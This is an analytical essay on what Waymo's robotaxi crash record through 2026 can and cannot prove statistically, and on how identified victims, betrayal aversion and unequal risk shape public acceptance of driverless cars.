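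The claim that people are wrong to reject a machine is most convincing when the machine pursues the same goal as a human and achieves it more often. It is not very convincing when someone rejects a robot for rescuing two drunk boaters instead of the person they hit, because the objector knows how many people died and disagrees about whom the robot should have saved. Decisions about life support can raise both questions: who makes fewer errors, and what the goal should be. An experiment could separate them by having a doctor and a machine follow the same written rules about patients' wishes and chances, with a named physician answerable for either one's decisions. If the machine made fewer errors both in ending life support and in continuing it, people who still insisted on the doctor could not be objecting to the machine's goals or to a lack of accountability. They might still want someone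 who can depart from the rules when a case calls for it, and the researchers would have to ask how many more wrongly ended lives they would accept to keep that discretion.

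## What a robotaxi safety record can prove

An experimenter can tell people that a machine saves more lives, but outside an experiment somebody has to count the machine's failures, choose which humans to compare it with, and wait until the difference is too large to be luck. Waymo's robotaxis are the best-documented case. They have driven far enough to show that they are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on similar streets, but their record is only now becoming long enough to draw any conclusions about deaths.

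### The record through June 2026

Waymo reports that its cars have driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its safety page compares their crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table converts the published percentages back into numbers of crashes. The intervals are calculated from the crash counts using the Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare, independent events. They allow for chance but not for errors in the estimates for human drivers.

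| Worst result of the crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

These gaps are too large to be due to chance. The expected number of injury crashes was five to six times the number the cars actually had. That is higher than the ratios of 2.4 and 4.0 for injuries in the Chinese and South Korean surveys, though the surveys' ratios for deaths were higher.

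Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, had published earlier versions of the comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. As *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts, they found 80 percent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and later split the crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven types. The largest reduction was at intersections, where a robotaxi can prevent some crashes by not running red lights. In the latest data, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. A robotaxi can do little to prevent an inattentive driver from hitting it from behind.

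*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an outside study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found a similar pattern over about 50 million driverless miles. The IIHS is a research body that American car insurers fund. Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers (95% interval 60 to 75 percent) and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. They hit the car in front 91 percent less often, and other drivers rear-ended them 40 percent less often.

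### Ruling out a human death rate

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organization, worked out how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill fewer people. Suppose that deaths happen independently, at a rate of *r* per mile. The probability of no deaths in *n* miles is then

exp(-*rn*).

If a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death and this probability is 5 percent or less, we can reject the idea that its true rate is as high as *r*. That requires

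*n* ≥ ln(20)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*.

Kalra and Paddock used the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives a requirement of 275 million miles. The rate rose to 1.38 in 2021 and has since fallen. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), from the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, puts it at 1.10 for 2025, which lowers the requirement to 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the requirement to 294 million. The requirement grows as human driving gets safer because the machine must be shown to have an even lower death rate.

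Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall just short of both figures. At the rate Waymo reports, more than 4 million miles a week, its cars would have covered the larger gap in about six weeks. But the test applies only if nobody has died, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. Humanoid Liability, a site that tracks such incidents, lists a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025, and a motorcyclist died in Arizona that September.

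With *k* deaths, the requirement is the *n* at which a fleet with death rate *r* would have a 5 percent chance of *k* deaths or fewer. The sum over the Poisson probabilities is

exp(-*rn*) × (1 + *rn* + (*rn*)²/2! + ... + (*rn*)^*k*/*k*!) = 0.05.

The national rate and Waymo's record also use different units. The national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while Waymo's record includes every crash involving one of its cars. The same rule should apply to human drivers. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles, about twice the national death rate. This is the fairer comparison because these drivers were in the same urban areas as Waymo's cars and off the freeways.

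| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at 1.10 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 431 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 572 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 705 million | 352 million |

If exactly two of Waymo's crashes through June were fatal, the record was about 14 million miles short of ruling out the human rate by the fairer comparison, and 300 million short by the cruder one. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it doesn't have enough miles. More miles will help only if few people die in the meantime. Repeating the test every month until the fleet passes would also raise the chance of it passing by luck above 5 percent.

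### Assigning deaths to a cause

Counting every death in a crash with a Waymo against the machine seems unfair. According to the company's account, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the motorcyclist in Arizona ran into the back of a Waymo. Another car then struck the rider. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

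Leaving such deaths out lowers the fleet's count, but the human rate it has to beat must then fall too, because many human drivers in fatal crashes did nothing wrong either. Suppose, for illustration, that drivers cause half of the fatal crashes they are in. The human rate falls from 2.2 to 1.1 per 100 million miles. A fleet that had caused no deaths would then need 272 million miles, twice as many as in the first row of the table's last column.

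Someone also has to judge who was to blame for each crash. Teoh's team judged that the Waymo was the main contributor in 5 of 64 driverless crashes and possibly in another 5. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 later crashes that caused an injury or triggered an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's cars may have made a few mistakes, mostly by stopping in the wrong place or for too long.

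In one of these crashes, two other vehicles collided while going around a Waymo that had stopped on a freeway, but neither hit the Waymo. The company leaves such crashes out of its comparison because police records don't list vehicles that weren't hit. The same rule applies to human drivers, but it favors whichever kind of driver more often causes crashes by getting in the way.

### Proving a smaller advantage

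The calculation so far tests only whether the machine is at least as deadly as human drivers. Showing that it is modestly safer takes much longer. Suppose that its true death rate is lower by a fraction *d*. Over *n* miles it should cause *drn* fewer deaths than human drivers, while chance moves its own total up or down by about the square root of (1 - *d*)*rn*. For the difference to stand out at 95 percent confidence, it has to be at least 1.645 times that amount, which gives

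*n* ≥ 2.71 × (1 - *d*) / (*d*²*r*).

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a car that halves the death rate needs about 500 million miles. One that is 20 percent safer needs 5 billion, the figure that *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) attributes to RAND, and one that is 10 percent safer needs 22 billion. Even these distances give only an even chance of success, because half the time the fleet will have slightly worse luck than average. Raising the chance to 80 percent takes about 11 billion miles for the car that is 20 percent safer. (The formula uses a bell curve, which is inaccurate when the expected number of deaths is very small.)

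At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need more than 20 years to reach 5 billion miles. RAND estimated how many lives would be lost by waiting for near-perfect cars instead of allowing cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers. No regulator could confirm from deaths alone that a new car was 10 percent safer.

Researchers therefore use injuries, which RAND put at 77 per 100 million miles, about 70 times the death rate. But injuries are only an indirect guide to deaths, because a car might avoid nearly all minor collisions and still have a rare fault that kills.

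### Which human drivers

Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives passenger vehicles in the same areas, including drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that this standard is far too low. Teoh and colleagues also caution that crashing less often than humans does not make the cars safe, but they defend the comparison because it reflects how people actually drive. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles drunk or sober people drive, so a crash rate for sober drivers alone is hard to calculate.

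The objection matters for persuasion because the median driver in Shariff's survey claimed to have only 34 percent as many accidents as the average driver. Waymo's record should still impress that driver, because its cars had about 18 percent of the expected injury crashes. That is roughly half of what the driver would have if the claim were true and applied to injuries.

The result also depends on which ordinary drivers the cars are compared with, most of all in San Francisco. Waymo's figure for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh's team got 1.27 for the whole urban area. Adding an allowance for unreported crashes, as Waymo does, raises the second figure to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap probably exists because Waymo gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most, and dense neighborhoods have more crashes per mile. In Phoenix, the two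 figures are almost identical after the allowance.

If Waymo had used 1.9 for San Francisco, its overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 71 percent instead of 82 percent. The weighting is reasonable, because a car that drives in a crowded downtown shouldn't be compared with drivers in quiet suburbs. But San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers, so the overall reduction depends heavily on the weighting there.

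### Where and when the cars drive

Robotaxis work on roads that their companies have chosen and, as Quartz (2026) notes, mapped in advance. To match those roads, Waymo and Teoh's team both left freeways out of the human figures, but some differences remain. In the IIHS study, 48 percent of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. None of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was above 45, compared with 20 percent of human drivers'.

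Waymo's crash record may look worse than it should because of when its cars drive. Crash rates are higher late at night, and 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo says it can't adjust for this because the mileage data for human drivers is a yearly average. None of Waymo's five cities gets much snow, so the record provides little evidence about its safety on icy roads.

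The results may not carry over to new places either. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) examines this problem for insurers when a fleet moves to unfamiliar roads. Waymo points to Atlanta, where its cars drove 5.4 million miles without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over that distance, so cars only as safe as human drivers would still have a 30 percent chance, exp(-1.2), of having none. The 86 percent reduction in injury crashes there is much better evidence.

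One company's safety record also can't show that another company's cars are safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system and found that it crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as the average human driver.

### Minor crashes that nobody reports

Federal rules have required robotaxi companies to report even slight contacts, while NHTSA estimates that human drivers fail to report 60 percent of crashes with only property damage and 32 percent of those with injuries.

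Teoh and colleagues read the written account of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Their figures depend heavily on these judgments. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each one; otherwise, all three discussed the case.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers (4.06) |
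|---|---|---|---|
| All on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% more |
| Those a reasonable person would or might report | 64 | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
| Those a reasonable person would clearly report | 25 | 0.5 | 88% fewer |

A critic could cite the first row and a company the last, and both would be describing the same cars. The middle row is the most sensible, but it depends on a judgment about how people report crashes, which varies between cities. In San Francisco, injury crashes made up 53 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix, which suggests that San Francisco's police record fewer minor crashes. This may be why Waymo's advantage in all crashes was only 35 percent there.

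Waymo responds to underreporting by concentrating on crashes that are hard to hide. It also raises the human injury figure to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82. For crashes in which an airbag deployed, Waymo makes no correction, and the reduction is also 82 percent.

Another weakness of injury counts is that an empty robotaxi has no occupants to injure. Nearly half of the Waymos in the crashes Teoh's team counted were empty. Of the crashes with an empty Waymo, 81 percent damaged only property, compared with 55 percent when someone was on board. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which they open have dropped just as much.

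### Old software and faults the whole fleet shares

Waymo adds up miles from every version of its software, so the total could hide a recent decline in safety. The company answers that recent miles dominate the total and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyze. Comparing its successive reports gives a rough check. Through December 2025, it had driven 170.7 million miles, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 83 percent fewer airbag crashes than expected at human crash rates. The totals through June 2026 imply reductions of about 82 and 80 percent over the newest 100 million miles, assuming human rates were similar in both periods, so there is no sign of a large change in either direction.

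Unlike human drivers, who make their mistakes separately, a fleet running the same software can make one mistake everywhere at once. The Poisson formula assumes that this never happens. Understanding AI reports that in April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan, some on freeways, and that several crashes seem to have followed.

A fault that occurs once in a billion miles on average and kills 50 people each time would add 5 deaths per 100 million miles, more than four times the current American road death rate. Yet a fleet would have a 76 percent chance of driving 271.3 million miles without encountering it. Past miles can't rule out such a fault, so Waymo relies on testing each software version before release and on a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An outsider who wants to check that argument needs access to the tests.

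### Remote staff and the company's own figures

Waymo's cars can request information from a human when they meet something confusing. The company says an outside audit found that this service follows good practice and that the cars are truly autonomous. But the crash record reflects the cars and the staff together, so it doesn't show how the software would do alone. Federal reports have made this harder to study because they don't distinguish between a person who advises a car and one who steers it. The combined record is the right one for a passenger who only wants to arrive unhurt, but it is less useful to someone asking whether a machine should make the decisions by itself.

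Waymo, which sells the rides, also supplies much of the evidence. It must report crashes to NHTSA, which can investigate suspected gaps, but the company publishes its mileage voluntarily. Teoh's team had to rely on that mileage and on crash descriptions that the companies had partly blacked out. But Waymo would have to have overstated its miles about threefold to erase the 68 percent advantage, and anyone can download its data. Its release notes (Waymo, 2025) explain changes of method and link to earlier versions. Most of its competitors publish too little for anyone to do the same calculation.

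Insurance claims are another check, with different weaknesses. Di Lillo and colleagues compared liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers from the same zip codes. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. Compared with human drivers of the newest cars, which have more safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. Claims don't depend on police reports, so errors in those reports can't explain the result. Claims are also a better measure of fault than crash counts, because people claim against the driver they hold responsible. The reinsurance company Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent. The IIHS result, however, can't have come from Waymo's weighting of neighborhoods.

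### Whether people believe the figures

In principle, an independent source should make the figures much more persuasive. Suppose someone thinks it 50 percent likely that robotaxis are safer than human drivers. They expect the company to publish favorable figures 95 percent of the time if the cars are safer, and 60 percent of the time if they aren't. After reading such figures, they should believe the claim with probability

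0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60) = 0.61.

If they think an outside institute would report favorable figures only 10 percent of the time when the cars aren't safer, the same figures from that institute should raise their belief that the cars are safer to 90 percent.

There is little direct evidence that people respond this way. Robertson found only a correlation between trusting AI companies and choosing the machine. Kramer's participants responded clearly to a claim of higher success when they imagined that a trusted authority had made it, but they were also considering other statements about computers, so the authority may not explain their response. Liu, Wang and colleagues state that outside testing can improve public acceptance of self-driving cars, but they measured crashes, not acceptance. A proper test would show people the same Waymo figures, attribute them at random to Waymo or to IIHS, and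 ask how much people believe the figures and whether they would ride in a Waymo car.

Published reactions to the IIHS study were mixed. The association of state highway safety offices (GHSA) repeated the main finding in *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026). On the car site Jalopnik, *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (Hughes, 2026) mocked the conclusion in its headline and stressed how hard it is to sort through crash data on self-driving cars. Streetsblog USA accepted that Waymo had beaten human drivers but objected to the benchmark. These reactions come from professional writers, so they are a poor guide to the public's. They do suggest that critics can turn to the method or the benchmark once an outside body has checked the numbers.

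People who believe the safety figures may still not accept the cars. The South Korean students trusted the safer self-driving taxi as much as a human driver but still feared it. One reader who commented on Understanding AI's review distrusted the cars' sudden braking, but first asked who had consulted the public before the cars arrived.

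## One known victim against many lives saved

Waymo's crash record implies that its cars had about 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The people those crashes would have hurt are statistical victims. Nobody can name them, because the crashes never happened. Anyone a robotaxi kills is an identified victim, with a name, a family and usually a photograph. If people care much more about identified victims, one death could turn them against a machine that saves many lives.

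### How much more people care about a known victim

In 1987, eighteen-month-old Jessica McClure spent 58 hours trapped in a well in Texas, and her family received more than $700,000 in donations. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, note that similar sums spent on preventive health care could save hundreds of children. They also point out that Jessica differed from a statistical child in several ways. The public knew her story, and the accident had already happened. She was certain to die without a rescue, and because she was the only person in danger, rescuing her would save everyone at risk.

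To test these differences one at a time, they wrote pairs of short scenarios and asked 86 people to rate how important it was to act in each. The table shows how many people gave a higher rating to each scenario in a pair.

| Scenario A | Scenario B | A higher | B higher | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a crash victim whom the text describes | Save an anonymous crash victim | 8 | 13 | 64 |
| Prevent ten certain deaths | Prevent ten deaths on average | 26 | 6 | 54 |
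| Save 25 of 25 people at risk | Save 25 of 50,000 people at risk | 44 | 13 | 29 |
| Find someone already exposed to a poison | Find someone about to be exposed | 12 | 24 | 50 |

Describing the victim, as a news report does, made no clear difference, though the description was only a sentence or two about a young secretary on her way to see her parents. The share of people saved mattered most, and it still mattered when another 41 people compared the scenarios side by side (21 against 3). But the share depends on which group is counted. A pedestrian killed by a robotaxi is the only person in danger on that street, but also one of the tens of thousands who die on American roads each year.

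Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, gave no personal details about the victim and varied only whether the victim had already been chosen, either by chance or by a charity. In a laboratory experiment, 76 students could share $10 with someone who had just lost theirs. Some drew the other person's number before deciding how much to give and others drew it afterwards, but nobody learned whose number it was. Those who drew first gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for the others.

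In a second experiment, 234 people in Pittsburgh earned $5 for a survey and then read a letter asking for money to house one of four families. They gave $2.93 on average if the letter said the charity had already chosen the family and $2.33 if it said the charity would choose later (*p* = .05). Neither version of the letter identified the family.

On this account, the people a robotaxi saves are at an even greater disadvantage than the family still to be chosen, because the charity would eventually pick a family, but nobody will ever know who would have died with a human driver.

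Research since then suggests that the effect is much smaller. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, pooled 41 studies and found an average correlation of .05 between identifying the victim and helping. That is about 0.1 standard deviations, half the average algorithm aversion that Zehnle and colleagues found. If one person reads an appeal with an identified victim and another reads one without, the first will be more generous about 53 times in 100. The effect was reliable mainly for single victims and in studies with features such as a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for needing help.

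Even Lee and Feeley's average may be too high. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Maier and colleagues (2024) failed to replicate a well-known experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic. They estimated that identifying the victim explained 0.0 percent of the variation in responses, with an upper limit of 0.3 percent. Lee and Feeley's average corresponds to 0.25 percent, just under that limit.

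Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, ran five studies with 7,996 people. In the first, 984 Americans said how much they would give towards Christmas presents for 20 children from poor families. Those who saw a photograph of one of the children offered an average of $64, and those who saw no photograph offered $73. The answers varied so much that the photograph's effect could have been anywhere from lowering offers by about $30 to raising them by about $14. In the next study, the researchers added the child's name and age and a few lines about her life. People felt stronger emotions but didn't offer more. In another study, a letter from parents to their child, who had died of cancer, drew smaller offers than a plain description of a hospital's work.

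So identifying a victim seems to raise donations by a tenth of a standard deviation at most, and perhaps not at all.

### From donating money to accepting a machine

Most of this research measures donations, often hypothetical ones, to victims who can still be helped. Someone who reads about a fatal crash cannot help the victim and has to decide whom to blame and whether the machine should stay on the road. Knowing the victim's name might affect anger more or less than it affects generosity.

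*Ethics of access to newly approved expensive medical treatments* provides some evidence from policy decisions. It describes discussions among stakeholders in a publicly funded healthcare system. Participants discussed limits on costly treatments in terms of probabilities and numbers, but became more inclined to make exceptions when they read about individual (fictitious) patients. They shifted most visibly after a patient representative told them that nobody else at the table knew what it was like to be ill and unable to get a treatment. The discussions had no control group, and the representative may have changed minds by giving the others new information. Still, people could similarly support a rule about robotaxis in general, then object once they meet someone it has harmed.

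No experiment appears to have randomly varied whether people can identify the victim of an automated decision. Bigman and Gray's surgery story comes closest. The patient had a name, Jason, and 72 percent of participants still chose the more accurate machine. But he had a name in every version, and the machine might save him, so sympathy for him was a reason to choose it.

An experiment could tell participants that robotaxis have killed 2 people over a distance in which human drivers would have killed 10, and give half of them the name and story of one of the dead. Other participants would read about human taxi drivers with the same record, again with half reading about a named victim, to test whether naming a victim harms the machine's reputation more than a human's. If the extra harm were only 0.1 standard deviations, the researchers would need about 3,100 people in each of the four groups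 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. They could also name someone whom the car had narrowly avoided, which might make people more willing to accept robotaxis.

People's judgments probably depend on whether they see the lives saved at the same time as the victim. Moche and colleagues note that donors mostly favor a single identified person when they judge each appeal separately, but typically prefer to help more people when they see one person and eight people together. A news report of a crash presents the victim alone unless the reporter includes the figures for human drivers.

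### Uber, Cruise and a cat called KitKat

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators later found that the safety driver behind the wheel had been looking at her phone. Uber stopped testing on public roads, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. The company sold its self-driving division two years later, according to NBC Bay Area. Shariff and colleagues mention that people threatened and attacked self-driving cars after the crash. However, the death followed failures by both the machine and the human who was supposed to correct it.

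On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi then drove another 20 feet to the curb, dragging the pedestrian. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks. According to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), the victim received a settlement of roughly $10 million, and state regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about what happened. General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

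The pedestrian survived and was never as widely known by name as Herzberg, but the consequences for Cruise were at least as severe. Regulators punished Cruise partly for how it had described the incident, and General Motors also blamed the cost of expanding the business. Cruise might have kept its permits if it had fully reported the dragging.

In October 2025, a Waymo robotaxi ran over KitKat, a cat that lived in a shop in San Francisco's Mission District. Neighbors built a shrine, and Jackie Fielder, who represents the area on the city's Board of Supervisors, called for voters in each county to decide whether robotaxis could operate there. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it pulled away, offered its sympathy and promised to donate to an animal charity.

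Human drivers regularly kill cats, and no one proposes a vote on human driving. KitKat was popular in the neighborhood, so his case fits the idea that people react more strongly to a victim they know. But his neighbors would have mourned him whoever was driving, and some of them may have already disliked robotaxis. The call for a vote was about who should get to decide, and a better safety record would not resolve that complaint.

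### Robotaxi incidents in 2026

In the best-known collision of 2026, an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. on January 23. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes the collision in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026) adds that the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children and a crossing guard nearby.

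According to Waymo's account in Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026), the car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit the child, whose injuries were minor. A moving car's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so braking had removed at least 87 percent of that energy. Waymo notified NHTSA the same day, and NHTSA opened an investigation.

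Whether this incident counts against the robotaxi depends on which human driver it is compared with. If most drivers would have hit the child at a higher speed, the child is the robotaxi's identified victim but was also saved from a worse injury. If a careful driver would have driven past a school at 10 miles per hour, the robotaxi caused an injury that the careful driver would have avoided. The braking figures alone are not enough to choose between these comparisons.

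*Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the robotaxi was empty and had slowed down in the fatal August crash, in which another car threw a man into its path. By late that month, the Denver newspaper Westword had counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo's cars, none of which observers considered the robotaxi's fault. In the other two, human drivers had rear-ended an empty Waymo, once in stopped traffic and once as it slowed to turn into a parking lot.

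Regulators have also acted when there was no victim. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. Waymo had also recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin, though it reported no collisions. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA began checking in November 2026 whether the December fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said it was in place.

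In the school bus case, NHTSA was protecting statistical victims, meaning children whom a robotaxi might hit one day. Hawkins (2026) also stresses in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that some problems have persisted after a software fix. A repeated fault can evidently cause concern without a known victim.

### Fear of riding since 2016

The American Automobile Association (AAA) has repeatedly asked Americans whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The figures below come from Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Fortune (2017), Shariff and colleagues' *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*, Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*, and KQAK's *AAA: Drivers Still Wary of Self-Driving Cars*.

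| Survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| October 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

Fear rose by 10 points between October 2017 and April 2018. Herzberg's death in March 2018 may have contributed, but so may the fatal crash that month of a Tesla using its driver-assistance system, or other news about self-driving cars during the half-year. Fear had also fallen by 15 points during 2017, so it can change a lot without a widely publicized death. By April 2018 it was still below its level of early 2017.

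The apparent trend in fear also depends on the baseline. Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) compared the 2019 result with 63 percent in 2017, which makes it look as if fear was still growing, but fear had fallen by 2 points since April 2018.

In the table, fear rose most between 2022 and 2023, by 13 points. AAA published the 2023 figure in March, seven months before the Cruise dragging and almost two years before what NBC Bay Area calls the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. After the dragging, fear was 2 points lower. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, a change of less than about 4 points could easily be chance, so the dragging may have had an effect too small for the survey to detect. It could also have kept fear from falling further.

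The 2016 and 2025 results may not be fully comparable. In 2025, 61 percent were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, 26 percent were unsure and 13 percent would trust the car. Leaving out "unsure" as an answer raises the share recorded as afraid, so a fair comparison requires that both surveys offered the same options. The trend also depends on the question. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis over those years, even though the share afraid to ride in a self-driving car fell from 71 to 61 percent.

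No pollster appears to have asked the same question shortly before and after KitKat's death or the incidents of 2026. The best evidence would come from a survey already under way when news of a death broke. Researchers could compare people who answered the day before with people who answered the day after, since little else would have had time to change.

### Novelty, coverage and betrayal

People can react strongly to one death for reasons other than knowing who died. Shariff and colleagues point out that none of the tens of thousands of other road deaths in the United States in 2018 received nearly as much attention as the Uber crash. Those victims also had names and families, but reporters covered Herzberg's death so heavily because a self-driving car had never killed a pedestrian before. That coverage made her an identified victim to millions of people.

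People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so heavy coverage can raise fear by making a crash easy to remember, even if reporters never name the victim. If people react strongly mainly because a crash is novel, their reactions should weaken as similar crashes accumulate, but may strengthen again with each new kind of crash, such as the first in which a robotaxi kills a child. Californians took a record number of driverless rides in September 2026, the month after the death in Dallas. That fits a weakening reaction, though Waymo's car was not to blame for the death and the service was also expanding.

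Another possible cause is betrayal aversion, the dislike of being harmed by a supposed protector. Shariff and colleagues describe a second experiment by Koehler and Gershoff (2003), in which people awarded punitive damages more often, and in larger amounts, when a fire had started in a smoke alarm than when it had started in a refrigerator. The victims had suffered the same kind of harm, so identification can't explain the difference. It also can't explain the choices in Koehler and Gershoff's vaccine experiment, in which there was no victim to identify because nobody had been hurt.

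But betrayal requires some kind of trust. A passenger who pays for a ride because the company advertises its safety can clearly claim to have been betrayed if the car crashes. Herzberg had not trusted Uber with anything, and a cat cannot trust a company. The public could feel betrayed by their deaths only if people took the industry's promise of safer roads as a promise to everyone.

Researchers could test this by describing the same death in several ways, varying whether the company advertised its cars as safer or as more convenient and whether the victim is named. If people object more when the company promised safety, whether or not the victim is named, betrayal contributes to their objections. If naming the victim increases objections equally after both kinds of advertisement, identification has a separate effect. Telling some participants that this was the first such death, and others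 that it was the tenth, would show how much novelty increases objections.

### When a machine kills different people

One objection to safer machines doesn't depend on any bias. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers would kill 100 people in a city and robotaxis would kill 20. The robotaxis make different mistakes, so perhaps only 5 of those 20 would have died anyway. Switching to robotaxis then saves 95 people and kills 15 who would have lived. Total deaths fall by 80, but the 15 gain nothing. Their families can say that the city sacrificed their relatives to make other people safer.

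The usual reply is that nobody knows beforehand which group they are in. If the city has a million residents who all face the same risk, robotaxis cut each person's chance of dying from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. Everyone, including the 15, therefore had good reason to prefer the robotaxis at the time of the decision. Keeping human drivers to protect the 15 would mean letting 95 others die, who also have families.

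This reply works only if switching from human drivers to robotaxis doesn't increase any resident's risk of death. The total risk across all residents could fall even if the risk rose for some of them.

Suppose that 900,000 of the residents mostly travel by car and 100,000 mostly walk. The table again uses invented figures.

| Residents | Deaths with human drivers | Deaths with robotaxis | Risk with human drivers | Risk with robotaxis |
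|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 who mostly travel by car | 90 | 15 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 60,000 |
| 100,000 who mostly walk | 10 | 15 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 6,667 |
| Everyone | 100 | 30 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 33,333 |

Total deaths fall by 70 percent, but the walkers know in advance that their own risk will rise by half. They have a legitimate complaint before anyone has died, especially if they never use the service. Jenni and Loewenstein cite the philosopher Douglas MacLean's view that society should distribute the risk of death equally or in proportion to the benefits people expect. By that standard, the city should make the cars safer for pedestrians before it expands the service, or slow them down where many people walk. Regulators can't tell from an overall crash rate whether a real fleet has this problem. They would need separate figures for passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and people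 in other cars.

When the risk does fall for everyone, the objection rules out too much. Almost any change to the roads alters who dies. A new traffic light sends drivers down other streets, and some of them will hit people they would not otherwise have hit. Early airbags killed some children who would have survived without them. Regulators required design changes and warned parents, but did not ban airbags. Someone who rejects every reform that kills anyone new would have to keep the roads as they are, and the people those reforms would have saved would die.

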